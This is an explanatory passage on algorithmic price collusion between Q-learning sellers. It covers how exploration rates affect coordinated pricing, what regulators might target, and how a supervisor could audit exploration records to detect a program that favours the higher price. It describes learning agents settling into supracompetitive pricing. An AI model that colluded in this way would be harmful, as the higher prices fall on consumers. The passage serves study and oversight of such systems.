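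Requiring more exploration is an unreliable way to lower prices. In Conjeaud's price simulations, collusion was strongest at moderate exploration rates. Very high rates can end coordinated pricing, but they also produce many random prices. All 15 prices in that market lay between the Nash price and the monopoly price, so if they were evenly spaced, a random price was on average halfway between the two. At ε = 0.5, the average price would then be at least a quarter of the way from the Nash price to the monopoly price, even if both sellers chose the Nash price whenever they weren't exploring. Random prices would raise the average less if sellers also tried prices below the Nash level.

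The running game has the same trade-off. An exploration rate of 0.7 is just above the level at which coupling becomes impossible in Banchio and Mantegazza's model. At this rate, two sellers that rank the low price first earn 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.38 each. At ε = 0.1, they would each earn more if coupled (0.855), but much less if not (0.14).

Conjeaud concludes that regulators should address the learning technology itself, because owners who choose their own exploration rates still earn more than the Nash payoff. He adds that no one knows how well Q-learners would do against other kinds of algorithm, or whether firms are likely to use them. The results on gradual adaptation give regulators another reason to consider more than ε, since two programs with the same exploration rate can favour different equilibria if they update their policies at different speeds.

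A supervisor could use exploration records to examine a program. Suppose two sellers have charged the high price for 1,000 rounds, apart from independent exploration at ε = 0.1. Each has tried the low price about 50 times, earning 0.955 on average, compared with 0.855 at the high price. The standard error is about 0.03, so the records show fairly clearly that the program ranks the less profitable price first. All the rewards have to come from the same period, or changes in the rival's behaviour would distort the comparison. For programs that remember earlier rounds, the supervisor would also have to include profits in the rounds after each price cut, when a rival playing Pavlov would retaliate.
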